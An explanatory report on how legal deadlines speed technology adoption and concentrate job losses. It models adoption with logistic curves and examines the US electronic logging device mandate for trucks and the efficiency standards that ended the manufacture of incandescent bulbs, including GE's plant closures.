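# How Regulatory Mandates Speed Up Technology Adoption and Concentrate Job Losses

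## What a legal deadline does to adoption and jobs

A mandate is a legal rule that requires a technology, bans an old one, or sets a standard that the old one cannot meet. Most new technologies spread without one. Buyers switch when the change looks worth its price, and the last may switch decades after the first. This is market adoption, which economists call diffusion. A mandate with a deadline can bring about the same change in a few years. If the new technology does work that people used to do, or ends demand for something that people used to make or repair, jobs disappear, and the faster change concentrates those losses in a shorter period.

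Concentrating job losses in a short period matters even when the deadline does not increase the eventual total. When a workforce shrinks slowly, much of the reduction can come from retirements, and retraining programmes and hiring employers can take in only so many people each year. Similarly, a safety requirement in rules on artificial intelligence could lead many employers to cut the same kind of job at about the same time.

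### Why buyers switch at different times

Buyers who turn down a new technology have usually only postponed adopting it. Hall (2004) explains in *Innovation and Diffusion* that the benefits arrive year by year for as long as the technology is in use, while much of the cost (the purchase, the training, the time spent learning) comes at the start and cannot be recovered. When the benefits are uncertain, waiting has value because another year may show whether the technology works. So a firm that expects to gain from a machine may still have good reason to delay buying it.

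Buyers also differ in what they stand to gain. The mechanical reaper was profitable only on farms above a certain size and worked poorly in small British fields divided by hedgerows, so Britain adopted it later than the United States. Costs also change over time. Tractors went on sale in 1910, but few American farmers bought them before 1920, even though their price fell most steeply before then. *Technology diffusion* (Stokey, 2021) reviews research that attributes much of the delay to cheap labour, since farm wages stayed flat until the mid-1930s and tractors, which save labour, spread fast once wages rose.

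The slow spread of information also delays adoption. In some models of diffusion, all buyers have the same tastes and face the same price, but adoption still takes years because each buyer hears about the product from a neighbour.

Equipment already in place can also slow adoption. Electric motors supplied about 4 percent of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1898 and took until about 1940 to level off near 90 percent. Hall reports that electric power required a complete redesign of the factory, so owners tended to install it when they built a new plant. It is less certain how much old equipment delays adoption in general. Edwin Mansfield's 1961 study of twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railroads, which Stokey also reviews, found an effect in the expected direction, but it was not statistically significant. In that study, half of the firms had adopted an innovation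 after an average of 7.8 years, with a range from 0.9 to 15, and full diffusion often took 20 years or more.

AT&T, the American telephone company, took nearly a century to replace its switchboard operators with automatic switching. Feigenbaum and Gross argue in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that it took so long because operators were central to almost everything else the company did, and because automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets.

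Adoption that is slow nationally can still be abrupt in one place, as when AT&T converted city by city. Adoption can also speed up without a law requiring it. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper on firms that combine people and machines, derives conditions under which AI first replaces workers gradually inside firms and then, as it improves, suddenly wipes out the firms that employ only people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases the official US job forecasts, *Employment Projections* (2026), on a historical record in which technology's effects on occupations "tend to be gradual, not sudden", and it warns that the method would probably fail if technology advanced much faster than before.

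### The adoption curve and the transition time

Plot the share of users who have switched against time and the result is usually an S: slow, then fast, then slow again. The standard formula for it is the logistic curve:

a(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − a₀)/a₀) · e^(−κt))

Here a(t) is the share of eventual users who have switched after t years, a₀ is that share at the start, e is about 2.718, and κ (kappa) is the speed of adoption. The fraction (1 − a₀)/a₀ is the ratio of eventual users who had not yet switched at the start to those who had. If a₀ is 10 percent, it equals 9.

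The curve follows from assuming that the share of users switching each year equals κ · a · (1 − a), where a is the share that has already switched. Growth is slow at first because a is small, and slow at the end because few users are left to switch.

The transition time is the number of years that adoption takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual level. Under the logistic curve, the ratio of switchers to non-switchers grows by a factor of e^κ every year. At 10 percent adoption that ratio is 1 to 9, and at 90 percent it is 9 to 1, so it has to grow 81-fold. That takes

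transition time = ln(81)/κ ≈ 4.39/κ years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. A κ of 0.30 gives 14.6 years, and a κ of 1 gives 4.4.

In *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic curves to national records of how technologies spread and kept 1,750 of them, covering 112 technologies. The median growth rate, κ, was 0.16, so a typical transition took 27.5 years. Technologies that replaced an existing one, as most mandated technologies do, spread more slowly, with a median κ of 0.13 (about 34 years), compared with 0.22 (about 20 years) for the others.

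These figures somewhat overstate how well the logistic curve fits, because the team dropped every record that it fitted poorly and the data cover only technologies that succeeded. κ is also hard to guess, since no combination of technology and country characteristics explained more than 32 percent of the variation in speed. Estimating the market speed of a particular device therefore requires evidence about that device.

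### The same losses in fewer years

Suppose a technology will eventually remove N jobs, and that jobs go in step with adoption. After t years N · a(t) of them have gone, and at any moment they are disappearing at a rate of N · κ · a · (1 − a) a year. The product a · (1 − a) is largest when half the users have switched, where it equals one quarter. Peak displacement, the largest number of jobs lost in any one year, is therefore about

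Nκ/4.

This formula includes the speed of adoption, but the total does not depend on it. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), a model of AI adoption, uses the same curve to vary the pace of automation while holding its amount fixed. The two speeds it compares, 0.30 and 1, work well for an example with 20,000 jobs.

At κ = 0.30 the peak is 20,000 × 0.30 / 4, or 1,500 jobs a year. At κ = 1 it is 5,000. If every employer keeps the old technology until a single legal date and drops it that day, all 20,000 go at once. (Nκ/4 is a momentary rate, and it overshoots when κ is very large. The exact loss over the worst twelve months is N · tanh(κ/4), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent: 1,497 and 4,898 jobs at the two speeds, rising towards 20,000 as the transition time shrinks to nothing.)

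The number of layoffs among those losses depends on attrition, the retirements and voluntary departures that let an employer shrink without dismissing anyone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational openings and separations* divides departures into labor force exits, where people stop working, and occupational transfers, where they move to a different kind of work. The bureau projects that across all American occupations, 4.7 percent of workers will exit and 5.9 percent will transfer in an average year between 2024 and 2034, 10.6 percent in all. Wolf and Lockard (2018) note in *Occupational separations* that employers in a declining occupation need not replace the people who leave.

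The Bureau expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, or about 75,000 a year, the largest loss of any major occupational group. But it also projects about 1.7 million openings a year in the same occupations, because so many workers leave them.

Attrition can prevent layoffs only while workers leave at least as fast as employers cut jobs. On the logistic curve, employers cut a fraction κ · a of the remaining jobs each year, and this fraction grows with adoption. If 10.6 percent of workers leave each year, layoffs begin when adoption passes 35 percent for κ = 0.30, or about 11 percent for κ = 1. If employers keep exactly the staff they need and the yearly departure rate s stays constant, total layoffs come to N · (1 − r + r · ln r), where r = s/κ.

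| Speed κ | Transition time | Peak displacement | Total jobs lost | Layoffs among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 27.5 years | 800 a year | 20,000 | 1,300 |
| 0.30 | 14.6 years | 1,500 a year | 20,000 | 5,600 |
| 1 | 4.4 years | 5,000 a year | 20,000 | 13,100 |
| Single date | none | 20,000 at once | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The last column is the least certain because it relies on workers transferring to other occupations, which requires those occupations to be hiring. If only labor force exits count, layoffs at κ = 0.30 roughly double, to 11,000. Turnover also differs between occupations. Software developers leave theirs at less than half the average rate, whereas telephone operators had high turnover. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, a summary of the AT&T research, suggests that the harm to operators was modest in absolute terms possibly because so many would have left the job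 anyway.

### Four kinds of mandate

Laws set deadlines in different ways, and the choice affects which workers are exposed. The OECD's *Technology standards*, an entry in a climate-policy database, covers rules that "require or prohibit" a technology, including bans and phase-outs. Rinscheid et al. (2021) also count taxes and the removal of subsidies as phase-out instruments. Taxes and subsidy removal raise the price of the old technology but still let buyers choose it, so they are not mandates.

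A required-use rule makes people adopt a particular technology by a set date. It threatens the jobs of people who did by hand what the technology now does, usually clerks and checkers employed by its users. The technology's makers and installers gain work, though the installers' gain lasts only until everyone has complied. One such rule in the United States made most truck drivers who kept paper logbooks switch to electronic logging devices.

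A sales ban stops new units from reaching the market but usually lets owners keep the ones they have, which is called grandfathering. Factory workers who make the old product lose their jobs by the date of the ban. Repairers keep theirs for longer because existing units wear out gradually. If units last ten years and their ages are evenly spread, about a tenth of the original stock wears out each year. Governments have phased in bans on refrigerants that damage the ozone layer or warm the climate.

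A switch-off date ends the old system for everyone, so even new equipment that depends on it stops working. People who run and maintain the old network or repair that equipment are at risk of losing their jobs, while installers get a rush of orders and then a slump. Analogue television ended this way, when broadcasters shut down their signals on dates that governments had set in advance.

A performance standard sets a required result, such as the light a lamp must give per watt, and lets manufacturers choose how to achieve it. If manufacturers can't redesign products that fall short, they are at risk, and so are installers and repairers whose skills are specific to those products. Ordinary incandescent lamps could not meet the efficiency standards adopted by the United States and the European Union.

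Manufacturers can often adapt. In *Dead End Ahead*, a study of phase-out policy and electric vehicles, Luetkehaus and Hoppmann (2024) argue that a credible ban pushes established manufacturers to overcome their inertia and makes them more likely to survive the change. Their argument is about firms, though, and a manufacturer can survive with fewer workers or different ones.

### Did the rule speed adoption, and did speed cost jobs?

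To find out whether a rule sped up adoption, an analyst has to compare the observed adoption curve with the one the market would have followed without the rule. The compression is the difference between the two transition times. If buyers were already switching when the legislature acted, the compression is much smaller than it appears on a before-and-after chart. Regulation can also slow adoption. Hall gives the example of plastic plumbing pipe, which lowers construction costs but spread slowly in many places because of existing building codes.

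The effect on jobs depends on compression and on whether the technology removes any work. The measured effect also changes over time. In the 20,000-job example, if 2,000 jobs have already gone when a mandate raises κ from 0.30 to 1, about 18,900 have gone in total five years later. The market would have removed 6,600 by then, so the mandate accounts for about 12,200. Blaming it for every job lost since it began would overstate its effect by more than a third. After twenty years the gap has shrunk to about 400 jobs, so a comparison made then would show almost no effect, although the 18,000 jobs that remained when the mandate began ended on average six years earlier than they would have without it.

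Heavy job losses can also occur without a mandate. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross compared American cities that AT&T converted to dial telephones at different times. The change eliminated most telephone operators' jobs. Young women who entered the labour market afterwards found clerical and service jobs instead, but ten years later the operators who had been employed at the time of the change were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work.

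## Estimating how much a deadline speeds adoption: truck logging devices

Once a rule takes effect, nobody can observe how adoption would have gone without it, so analysts have to estimate that path from older data and from similar technologies. Electronic logging devices in American trucks are a useful test of this method. The deadline fell on a single day, but carriers (trucking companies) had known for years that some such rule was likely, and adoption rates already differed widely between large and small carriers when it arrived.

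An electronic logging device connects to a truck's engine and records when the truck is moving. It replaces the paper logbook that drivers used to show they had followed the federal hours-of-service rules, which limit how long they may drive before they rest.

### Reconstructing the market's curve

The work starts with adoption data from before anyone expected the rule. A logistic curve turns into a straight line if one plots its log-odds, ln(a/(1 − a)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of users who have switched to users who have not. The slope of that line is κ, the speed of adoption, so two observations are enough for a first estimate:

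κ = [ln(a₂/(1 − a₂)) − ln(a₁/(1 − a₁))] / (t₂ − t₁)

where a₁ and a₂ are the shares that had switched at times t₁ and t₂. Suppose that 10 percent of users have a device in year 0 and 20 percent have one in year 5. The log-odds rise from −2.20 to −1.39, so κ is 0.81/5, or about 0.16, and the market would need 27 years to go from 10 to 90 percent.

That calculation assumes that everyone would eventually have switched. If only half of the users would ever have wanted the device, the same two observations represent 20 and 40 percent of the eventual market. The estimate of κ is then higher, at about 0.20, but the curve levels off with half the users still on the old technology. Early data are rarely enough to determine which ceiling is right, so the analyst needs other evidence to choose one, such as which users would gain nothing from the device.

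Analysts can check the fitted speed against the adoption speeds of comparison technologies, or use those speeds instead when there is too little early data to fit.

Firms that expect a rule often buy before they have to, and their purchases can contaminate the baseline. In the same invented example, suppose the government announces a mandate in year 5, adoption reaches 60 percent in year 12, and the deadline raises it to 90 percent in year 13. The line fitted to data from before the announcement predicts 44 percent market adoption in year 12, so anticipation accounts for about 16 of the 60 points. An analyst who instead fits one line through all three observations up to year 12 gets a κ of 0.22 and a market transition time of 20 years. The actual transition took 13 years, so the estimated compression is 7 years with the contaminated baseline and 14 with the clean one.

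The remedy is to end the fitting period on the date when the rule became credible. Since that date is debatable, it is worth repeating the fit with one or two others. Anticipation can also delay adoption, because a firm that expects a new technical standard may put off buying a device that the standard could make obsolete. Adoption then falls below the path it would have followed without the rule before the deadline and jumps above it afterwards.

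The last step is to measure the gap, either in years (how much sooner adoption reached a given share) or in share (how many more users had switched by a given date). The gap in share is the better starting point for a job estimate because it shows how much of the old work had already gone. The result also depends on whether the analyst counts firms or trucks. A survey of firms gives a carrier with one truck the same weight as a carrier with ten thousand, so if large firms adopt first, the share of trucks with the devices is well above the share of firms using them.

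### What similar technologies suggest

Greene and colleagues offer the widest set of records for comparison rates. They calculated their 27.5-year median from 1,750 records, drawn from 5,990 national series in 228 countries. Each of the 1,750 had a fitted curve that explained at least 95 percent of the variation.

Simple technologies spread faster than complex ones, with a median κ of 0.19 against 0.12, and standardised products spread faster than customised ones. Small, cheap and short-lived technologies also spread faster, as did more recent ones. A technology that reached the market a decade later than another had a predicted κ about 0.02 higher.

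Size, material use and lifetime were no longer associated with adoption speed when the analysis was limited to technologies that mainly firms adopt. A logging device would therefore not necessarily spread quickly, even though it is small, standardised and fairly recent. The groups it most obviously belongs to have quite different adoption speeds.

| Group of technologies | National records | Median κ | Middle half of records | Transition time at the median |
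|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 197 | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.35 | 17 years |
| Adopted mainly by firms | 472 | 0.16 | 0.10 to 0.28 | 27 years |
| Replacing an existing technology | 914 | 0.13 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 34 years |

The digital rate is probably too fast for a device that a trucking company buys, because the dataset includes consumer products such as cellphones and home internet access, and individuals adopted faster than firms. The dataset also includes technologies that governments promote or require, such as vaccines and pollution controls for boilers, so adoption driven by the market alone may be somewhat slower.

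Such traits explain so little of the variation in adoption speed that no formula can combine the three medians into one rate for logging devices. A range from 0.13 to 0.26 is more defensible, and the final estimate of how much the deadline shortened adoption should reflect that full range.

### Seven years of warning

In its final rule, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA, 2015) recounts how the requirement developed. The dates help determine when carriers began to expect it.

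| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Federal regulations set standards for automatic on-board recorders, which carriers may use instead of paper logs |
| April 2010 | The agency requires recorders for carriers with serious hours violations |
| February 2011 | The agency proposes to extend the requirement to a much larger group |
| August 2011 | A federal appeals court vacates the 2010 rule |
| 2012 | Congress directs the agency to require the devices |
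| March 2014 | The agency proposes new technical standards |
| December 2015 | The agency publishes the final rule |
| 18 December 2017 | Deadline for most carriers |
| 1 April 2018 | Strict enforcement begins |
| 16 December 2019 | Last day for the older recorders |

The 2010 rule applied only to carriers whose records showed a violation rate of 10 percent or more for any of a list of hours regulations. It would have required them to fit recorders in all their trucks for two years. The agency expected the rule to cover about 2,800 carriers in the first year and 5,700 in each later year. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association challenged it, and the court struck it down because the agency had not considered, as a statute required, whether carriers would use the recorders to harass drivers.

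February 2011 is therefore the best date to end the fitting period. Before then, most carriers had no reason to think the requirement would apply to them. The 2012 statute is a reasonable alternative because it required the agency to act. December 2015, when the final rule was published, is too late because the baseline would include years of purchases by carriers that expected the rule.

Anticipation of the mandate probably slowed adoption at first and then sped it up. After the court's decision, the only technical standard in force was the one from 1988, which the agency called dated. Between 2011 and 2014, a carrier could be fairly sure that a mandate was coming without knowing which device would satisfy it, which was a good reason to wait. The final rule then gave carriers a reason to hurry, because any carrier that installed a compliant recorder of the older type before the deadline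 could keep using it for two more years. An adoption count should include those older recorders, since they also replaced the paper log.

Exempt drivers do not belong in the count of eventual users. Drivers may keep using paper logs if they need a log on no more than 8 days in any 30, deliver a vehicle by driving it, or drive a truck older than model year 2000. Drivers on short local runs who work from timecards do not keep logs at all. Including these drivers would make adoption appear to stall below 100 percent even if everyone covered by the mandate had complied.

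The exemption for old trucks could also slow adoption among drivers the rule covers, because a carrier can avoid the device by buying or keeping an old truck. In 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation listed the agency's decision to affirm the exemption among its measures to support truck drivers.

### Who had a device when the deadline came

*Electronic Logging Device Compliance of Small and Medium Size Motor Carriers* (Miller, Bolumole and Schwieterman, 2020) excludes large carriers because they had already mostly finished installing the devices. It uses data from CarrierLists, an industry data vendor that began weekly surveys of small and medium-sized carriers in September 2017, asking whether they had complied with the rule or had started installing devices. The combined data covered 3,910 carriers up to December.

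Within this group, larger carriers and those operating over a wider area were more likely to have complied, though the relationship with size was not linear. As the deadline approached, size mattered less and operating area mattered more.

Miller and colleagues explain the pattern partly by how useful the device is to its buyer. A company with hundreds of drivers spread across the country can't easily see what they are doing, so its managers benefit from a machine that reports drivers' hours whether or not the law requires it, but a driver who owns one truck has nobody to monitor. Small firms also have less capital and, on this account, face less attention from regulators. As the deadline approached, the threat of penalties reached carriers of every size and began to outweigh these differences.

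A November 2017 survey found that about 40 percent of smaller fleets had complied or had begun to. That figure includes carriers that had only started. The deadline was also already close, so some of the carriers had acted because of the rule. The share that would have had devices without the rule must have been lower.

Many of the others objected to the rule itself. In late November, DiGiacomo (2017) testified to a House committee for an association of more than 8,000 small carriers and called the mandate the most pressing and oppressive regulation truckers faced. Miller and colleagues note that some carriers also wrongly believed the device would alert the police when a driver broke the hours rules.

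From 18 December 2017, carriers without devices risked only fines. On 1 April 2018, inspectors began taking trucks without devices out of service, and violations began to count against a carrier's federal safety scores. This made 1 April the effective deadline for small carriers that had decided to hold out as long as possible.

### How many years the deadline saved

The evidence on earlier years shows which kinds of carrier had recorders, but it does not include yearly figures to fit a curve to. The estimate therefore has to use the comparison speeds, along with a starting and a finishing share for the smaller fleets. The highest reasonable starting share is 40 percent, and 20 percent would be right if half of the carriers in the November survey had moved only because of the rule. The finishing share is 90 percent, on the assumption that strict enforcement had brought that many smaller fleets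 into compliance by April 2018. The market would have needed the following times to get from each starting share to 90 percent.

| Market speed κ | From 40 to 90 percent | From 20 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (replacing an existing technology) | 20 years | 28 years |
| 0.16 (adopted mainly by firms) | 16 years | 22 years |
| 0.26 (digital) | 10 years | 14 years |

Under these assumptions, smaller fleets went from 40 to 90 percent adoption in about four and a half months. If they were at 20 percent when the final rule appeared in December 2015, they took a little over two years to reach 90 percent. In that case, the deadline brought adoption forward by 10 to 25 years. The range is wide mostly because κ is uncertain, and better survey data on 2017 would do little to narrow it.

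Almost all of the speedup came in the late part of the adoption curve. At a κ of 0.16, a market takes about 11 years to go from 10 to 40 percent adoption and another 16 to reach 90 percent. Carriers in the first part of the curve had adopted the devices for their own reasons, without needing a deadline. The mandate shortened the slow final part to a few months, and the carriers in that part were overwhelmingly small. Measured in trucks, the speedup was smaller than these figures suggest, because the large fleets that had already switched have many more trucks per firm.

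All of this assumes that the holdouts would have switched eventually, and there are reasons to doubt it. The agency estimated that the devices would cost carriers about $1.0 billion a year and save $2.4 billion a year in paperwork. If small carriers had believed those figures, most would have bought the devices without a mandate. Either the savings were worth less to them than the agency supposed, or paper logs had an advantage that no official analysis could count as a benefit. Paper logs were so easy to falsify that people in the industry called them "joke books", and drivers who falsified them could drive longer and earn more.

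If that advantage kept small carriers on paper, adoption without the mandate would have levelled off well below 100 percent, and the mandate forced the last group of carriers to buy devices they would never otherwise have bought. Measuring this effect in years of earlier adoption understates it, so it is better to report separately the share of users who would never have adopted without the mandate.

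### The clerks' share of the savings

The agency counted $2,437.6 million a year in paperwork savings, at 2013 prices. Of this, $1,877.2 million, or 77 percent, was the value of the time drivers would save by no longer filling in and submitting paper logs. Another $433.9 million, or 18 percent, was the value of the time office staff would save by no longer processing them. The remaining $126.6 million was the cost of the logbooks.

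To convert the clerical figure into jobs, an analyst has to assume an hourly labor cost. At $30 including benefits, $433.9 million buys about 14.5 million hours, or the work of about 7,200 full-time employees. At $40 an hour the estimate is 5,400 employees, and at $25 it is 8,700. All three estimates are small compared with the 75,000 office and administrative jobs that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the American economy to lose in an average year.

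The 7,200 full-time posts are a conversion from hours saved, and those hours were spread across many carriers. Miller and colleagues quote the agency's estimate that compliance would cost an average of $495 per truck per year. If the agency's total cost for new devices rests on the same average, it covers about 2.1 million trucks. The clerical time saved would then be about seven hours per truck per year, and a carrier would need nearly 290 trucks to save the hours of one full-time post. DiGiacomo put the average fleet in the small carriers' association at 16 trucks. In a firm of that size, the device would save about two hours of office work a week.

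The large carriers, which employed whole rooms of log clerks, had switched earlier and voluntarily. The deadline therefore sped up adoption most in the firms with the fewest clerical jobs to lose. In a large firm, normal turnover could have covered much of the reduction. In an office of ten people with average turnover, about one person would leave in a year, which is as many as a fleet of 290 trucks would need to cut.

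The agency's figure is a forecast made two years before the deadline, and its accounts assign a dollar value to the clerks' hours but don't track what happens to the clerks themselves. National employment figures for the years after 2017 would be a poor guide, because a loss of a few thousand jobs spread over many firms and several years would be hidden by other changes in office work. The payroll records of large carriers, before and after each one converted, would show much more. Feigenbaum and Gross used this method to study telephone operators, city by city.

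The drivers' $1.9 billion in savings did not remove any driving jobs because it was spread across two million trucks. At the same hourly rate, that is about 30 hours per truck per year, or seven to eight minutes per working day, which is too little to let anyone employ fewer drivers.

### Would drivers quit?

The agency expected driver employment to rise slightly. If some drivers had been exceeding the legal hours, moving the same freight legally would take more people. The agency estimated that the extra drivers and trucks would cost carriers $790.4 million a year, nearly twice the value of the clerical time saved.

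Many drivers and small carriers said they would leave. A recruiter for a small Canadian carrier told the agency that most of the owner-operators it had spoken to would give up express work into the United States or retire from trucking. Other carriers feared the cost would put them out of business.

Such statements are weak evidence of what people later did, because the people making them wanted to stop the rule and could threaten to quit without following through. Trade-press surveys of drivers' incomes are also flawed, because readers choose whether to answer and drivers who have left the industry are missing from the sample.

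Counts of one-truck carriers before and after the deadline are a better test, but they also need interpreting. An owner who sells the truck and takes a job with a large fleet drops out of the count but still drives a truck, so a falling count would not prove that drivers had lost work. The count could also stay steady despite many departures if high freight rates drew newcomers to buy trucks, and freight demand was strong in 2018.

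Enough one-truck carriers were still on the road in the months after the deadline for researchers to measure how their behaviour had changed.

The device also made it easier for carriers to monitor drivers. The final rule requires it to record location only to within about a mile while the driver is working, and does not require live tracking. The rule prohibits carriers from using the device to harass drivers and lets drivers silence it while they sleep. But employers may collect more than the rule requires. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* compares the mandate to an order that everybody carry a telephone, which in practice would mean a smartphone with all its other functions. Once carriers have bought the required hardware, they can add wider monitoring at little cost.

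### Fewer hours violations, more speeding

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, measured how the deadline affected drivers' conduct. They examined four million roadside inspections, and all the crashes that carriers must report to the federal government, between 1 January 2017 and 1 September 2018. Because weather, traffic and inspection practice also change over time, they used eight large carriers that had installed devices years earlier as a control group. The deadline changed nothing in those trucks, so changes in their records over the period reflect other factors. The estimated effect of the mandate is the difference between the change at small carriers and the change at these large carriers.

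Carriers with a single truck had 43 percent fewer hours-of-service violations after the mandate. They also had 26 percent more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often. Their crashes did not fall, and may have risen.

The agency had forecast that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and save 26 lives a year. According to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, earlier research had found that fatal truck crashes had only a limited link to fatigue and a much stronger one to unsafe driving.

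Scott and colleagues think drivers who could no longer stretch their hours tried to cover more miles within them, which they call offence displacement, a term from criminology. Balthrop told Heavy Duty Trucking that the rise in speeding was a sign that drivers were rushing to finish their loads in a fixed period.

The design is good, but a company with thousands of trucks is an imperfect comparison for a driver with one. If small carriers responded more strongly than large ones to the high freight rates of 2018, some of the extra speeding came from the market rather than the device. The data also end only five months after strict enforcement began, so they can't show whether the extra speeding lasted. Even so, hours violations fell substantially among the carriers that had waited for the deadline, where an effect of compressed adoption should appear. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to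 make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reports that the government cannot confirm that the mandate has improved safety.

Even with the devices, small carriers broke the hours rules more often than the control group did. The quality of the devices they bought may partly explain this.

### Devices that let drivers cheat

Manufacturers certify their own logging devices by testing them however they like, declaring that they meet the federal specifications, and registering them on a list from which carriers must choose. When a deadline forces hundreds of thousands of reluctant buyers to shop at about the same time, it creates demand for the cheapest registered device and for devices that help drivers cheat.

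On 12 November 2026 the agency carried out its largest removal of devices from the list. It revoked 121 devices and providers withdrew another 12 themselves, so 133 came off the list (Lockridge, *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device Lisst*, 2026). FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026) counts only the revocations. Six days later the agency put one device back, while more than 100 remained off (FleetOwner, *FMCSA reinstates Forza ELD after temporary removal from approved device list*, 2026).

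The agency alleged that some providers ran a support line that carriers could call to have driving time erased and false rest periods added while the truck was on the road. Others, it said, uploaded falsified logs during roadside inspections. Some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour, which made the time spent driving look shorter.

Removals had been speeding up. CDLLife's *Truckers back to paper logs as FMCSA removes 12 ELDs* (2026) reports that FMCSA revoked 79 devices between January 2025 and 20 May 2026, fewer than it revoked on a single day in November.

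Fraudulent devices make adoption harder to measure. A truck with one counts as having switched, although its records may be no more accurate than the paper logs they replaced. The 90 percent assumed for April 2018 is therefore the share of trucks with any device, and the share with a device that did what the law intended was lower by an unknown amount.

Carriers that bought the revoked devices now face a second, much shorter deadline: they have 60 days to replace them, after which inspectors may take their trucks out of service. The American Trucking Associations, the industry's largest trade group, wants independent bodies to certify devices before they are added to the list. Critics have questioned self-certification since before the mandate took effect.

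## Counting the jobs tied to the old technology: incandescent lamps

Trucking companies could do without log clerks only once the new devices were working, but manufacturers can cut jobs much earlier. General Electric closed its last American factory for ordinary household light bulbs in September 2010, fifteen months before the first national efficiency standard for those bulbs took effect. People disagreed at the time about whether the law caused the closure, and the first step in settling the question is to count the jobs that depended on the old bulb.

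The first step is to list the plants and occupations that exist only for the old product, including suppliers that sell mainly to those plants. If plant i employs Lᵢ people and a share cᵢ of its output goes into products that the rule bars, then

exposed jobs = Σ cᵢLᵢ,

where Σ means the sum over all plants. The next step is to find out where factories make the replacement, because a new job in another country does nothing for the person who lost the old one. The last is to estimate how many exposed jobs would have gone anyway, through foreign competition, recession or falling demand. Only the remainder is the rule's effect.

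### What the 2007 act required

President George W. Bush signed the *Energy Independence and Security Act* on 19 December 2007. It capped the power an ordinary incandescent bulb could draw for a given light output in lumens. GE (2010) listed these limits for its customers.

| Old bulb | Light output | New maximum | National date | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 watts | 1,490 to 2,600 lumens | 72 watts | 1 January 2012 | 2011 |
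| 75 watts | 1,050 to 1,489 lumens | 53 watts | 1 January 2013 | 2012 |
| 60 watts | 750 to 1,049 lumens | 43 watts | 1 January 2014 | 2013 |
| 40 watts | 310 to 749 lumens | 29 watts | 1 January 2014 | 2013 |

These limits cut power use by a little over a quarter. Halogen bulbs, a more efficient type of incandescent, could meet them, so the act did not ban incandescent technology outright. A second stage was much stricter. If the Department of Energy failed to adopt an adequate standard, the act would bar the sale of general-purpose bulbs giving less than 45 lumens per watt. A 1,600-lumen bulb, about as bright as an old 100-watt one, could draw no more than 36 watts. According to Green Building Advisor's *Energy Department Reverses Light Bulb Standards*, the manufacturers' trade association conceded in 2019 that its members had not managed to make an incandescent bulb that efficient.

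The act also excluded 22 bulb shapes and uses, including appliance bulbs, from its definition of an ordinary incandescent bulb, which affects the job count.

### Which jobs depended on the old bulb

On 4 October 2007, eleven weeks before the act became law, General Electric announced about 1,400 job cuts in its lighting division. GreenBiz's *GE Restructuring Operations to Phase Out Low-Efficiency Incandescents* described the plan as closing seven incandescent bulb plants. GE's own announcement, *Consumer & Industrial Announces Intention to Restructure Its Lighting Business* (2007), lists about 900 of the jobs in Rio de Janeiro and about 425 in the United States, some of which were to move to other American sites. Another 80 depended on work leaving plants in Mexico and the United States.

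The seven plants were the Rio operation and six factories in Ohio. Associated Press' *GE Closing Lighting Plants In Brazil And Ohio* lists two in Cleveland and one each in Willoughby, Niles, Conneaut and Austintown. The Willoughby factory, at least, probably did not make household bulbs. The Department of Labor (2009) calls it the Lucalox plant, after General Electric's brand of high-pressure sodium lamps, which are mostly for street lighting.

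In 2009 the company announced three more American closures, with 437 jobs between them. The job figures below come from the Associated Press report *General Electric plans to close bulb-assembly factory*. The other details come from federal investigations under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. The Department of Labor published its Winchester findings in *Certification Regarding Eligibility To Apply for Worker Adjustment Assistance* (2009) and issued certifications for Lexington (2010) and Niles (2010).

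| Plant | Jobs | Product | The department's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winchester, Virginia | 203 | Bulbs for appliances and ceiling fans | The company shifted production to China and Mexico |
| Lexington, Kentucky | 125 | Glass envelopes for bulbs | The plant supplied a firm whose workers had lost jobs to trade |
| Niles, Ohio | 109 | Glass reflectors and lenses for spotlights and floodlights | The company bought similar parts from China |

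The household limits did not cover reflector lamps, which had their own federal standard, so the count excludes the Niles jobs, leaving 328.

Winchester is harder to classify because the descriptions of its products differ. General Electric called it the last American factory making common household bulbs, but the department's investigators described its products as appliance and ceiling-fan bulbs, and the act exempted appliance bulbs. Production records by bulb type would show how much of the output the law barred. If half of Winchester's output and half of the glass from Lexington were exempt, the count would fall from 328 to 164.

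Company headcounts can also be too low, because they may leave out leased cleaners and temporary staff, whom the certifications for Winchester and Lexington cover along with the company's own employees. A plant in Niles appears in both the 2007 and the 2009 announcements, so adding up press reports could count the same jobs twice. Treating the whole industry as exposed would be the worst error, since General Electric had about 7,000 American lighting employees in 2007, sixteen times the number in the three plants it listed in 2009.

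Few jobs outside the factories depended on the old bulb. Shops sell whatever kind is available, and most people change their own.

### Why the new jobs went elsewhere

The leading replacement in 2010 was the compact fluorescent lamp, a spiral glass tube that uses about 75 percent less electricity than an incandescent lamp. The Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, reports that Ed Hammer, an American engineer at General Electric, invented the spiral lamp after the 1973 energy crisis. Bending the glass took so much hand labour that Hammer estimated the company would need 40,000 glass blowers, and it invested in other kinds of lighting instead.

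In the early 1990s Ellis Yan, a Chinese immigrant to the United States who already owned a lighting business in China, had workers there bend the tubes for compact fluorescent lamps by hand beside furnaces. His factories went on to employ as many as 14,000 people, and by 2010 he claimed to make more than half of the compact fluorescents sold in the United States, where none of the major brands made them.

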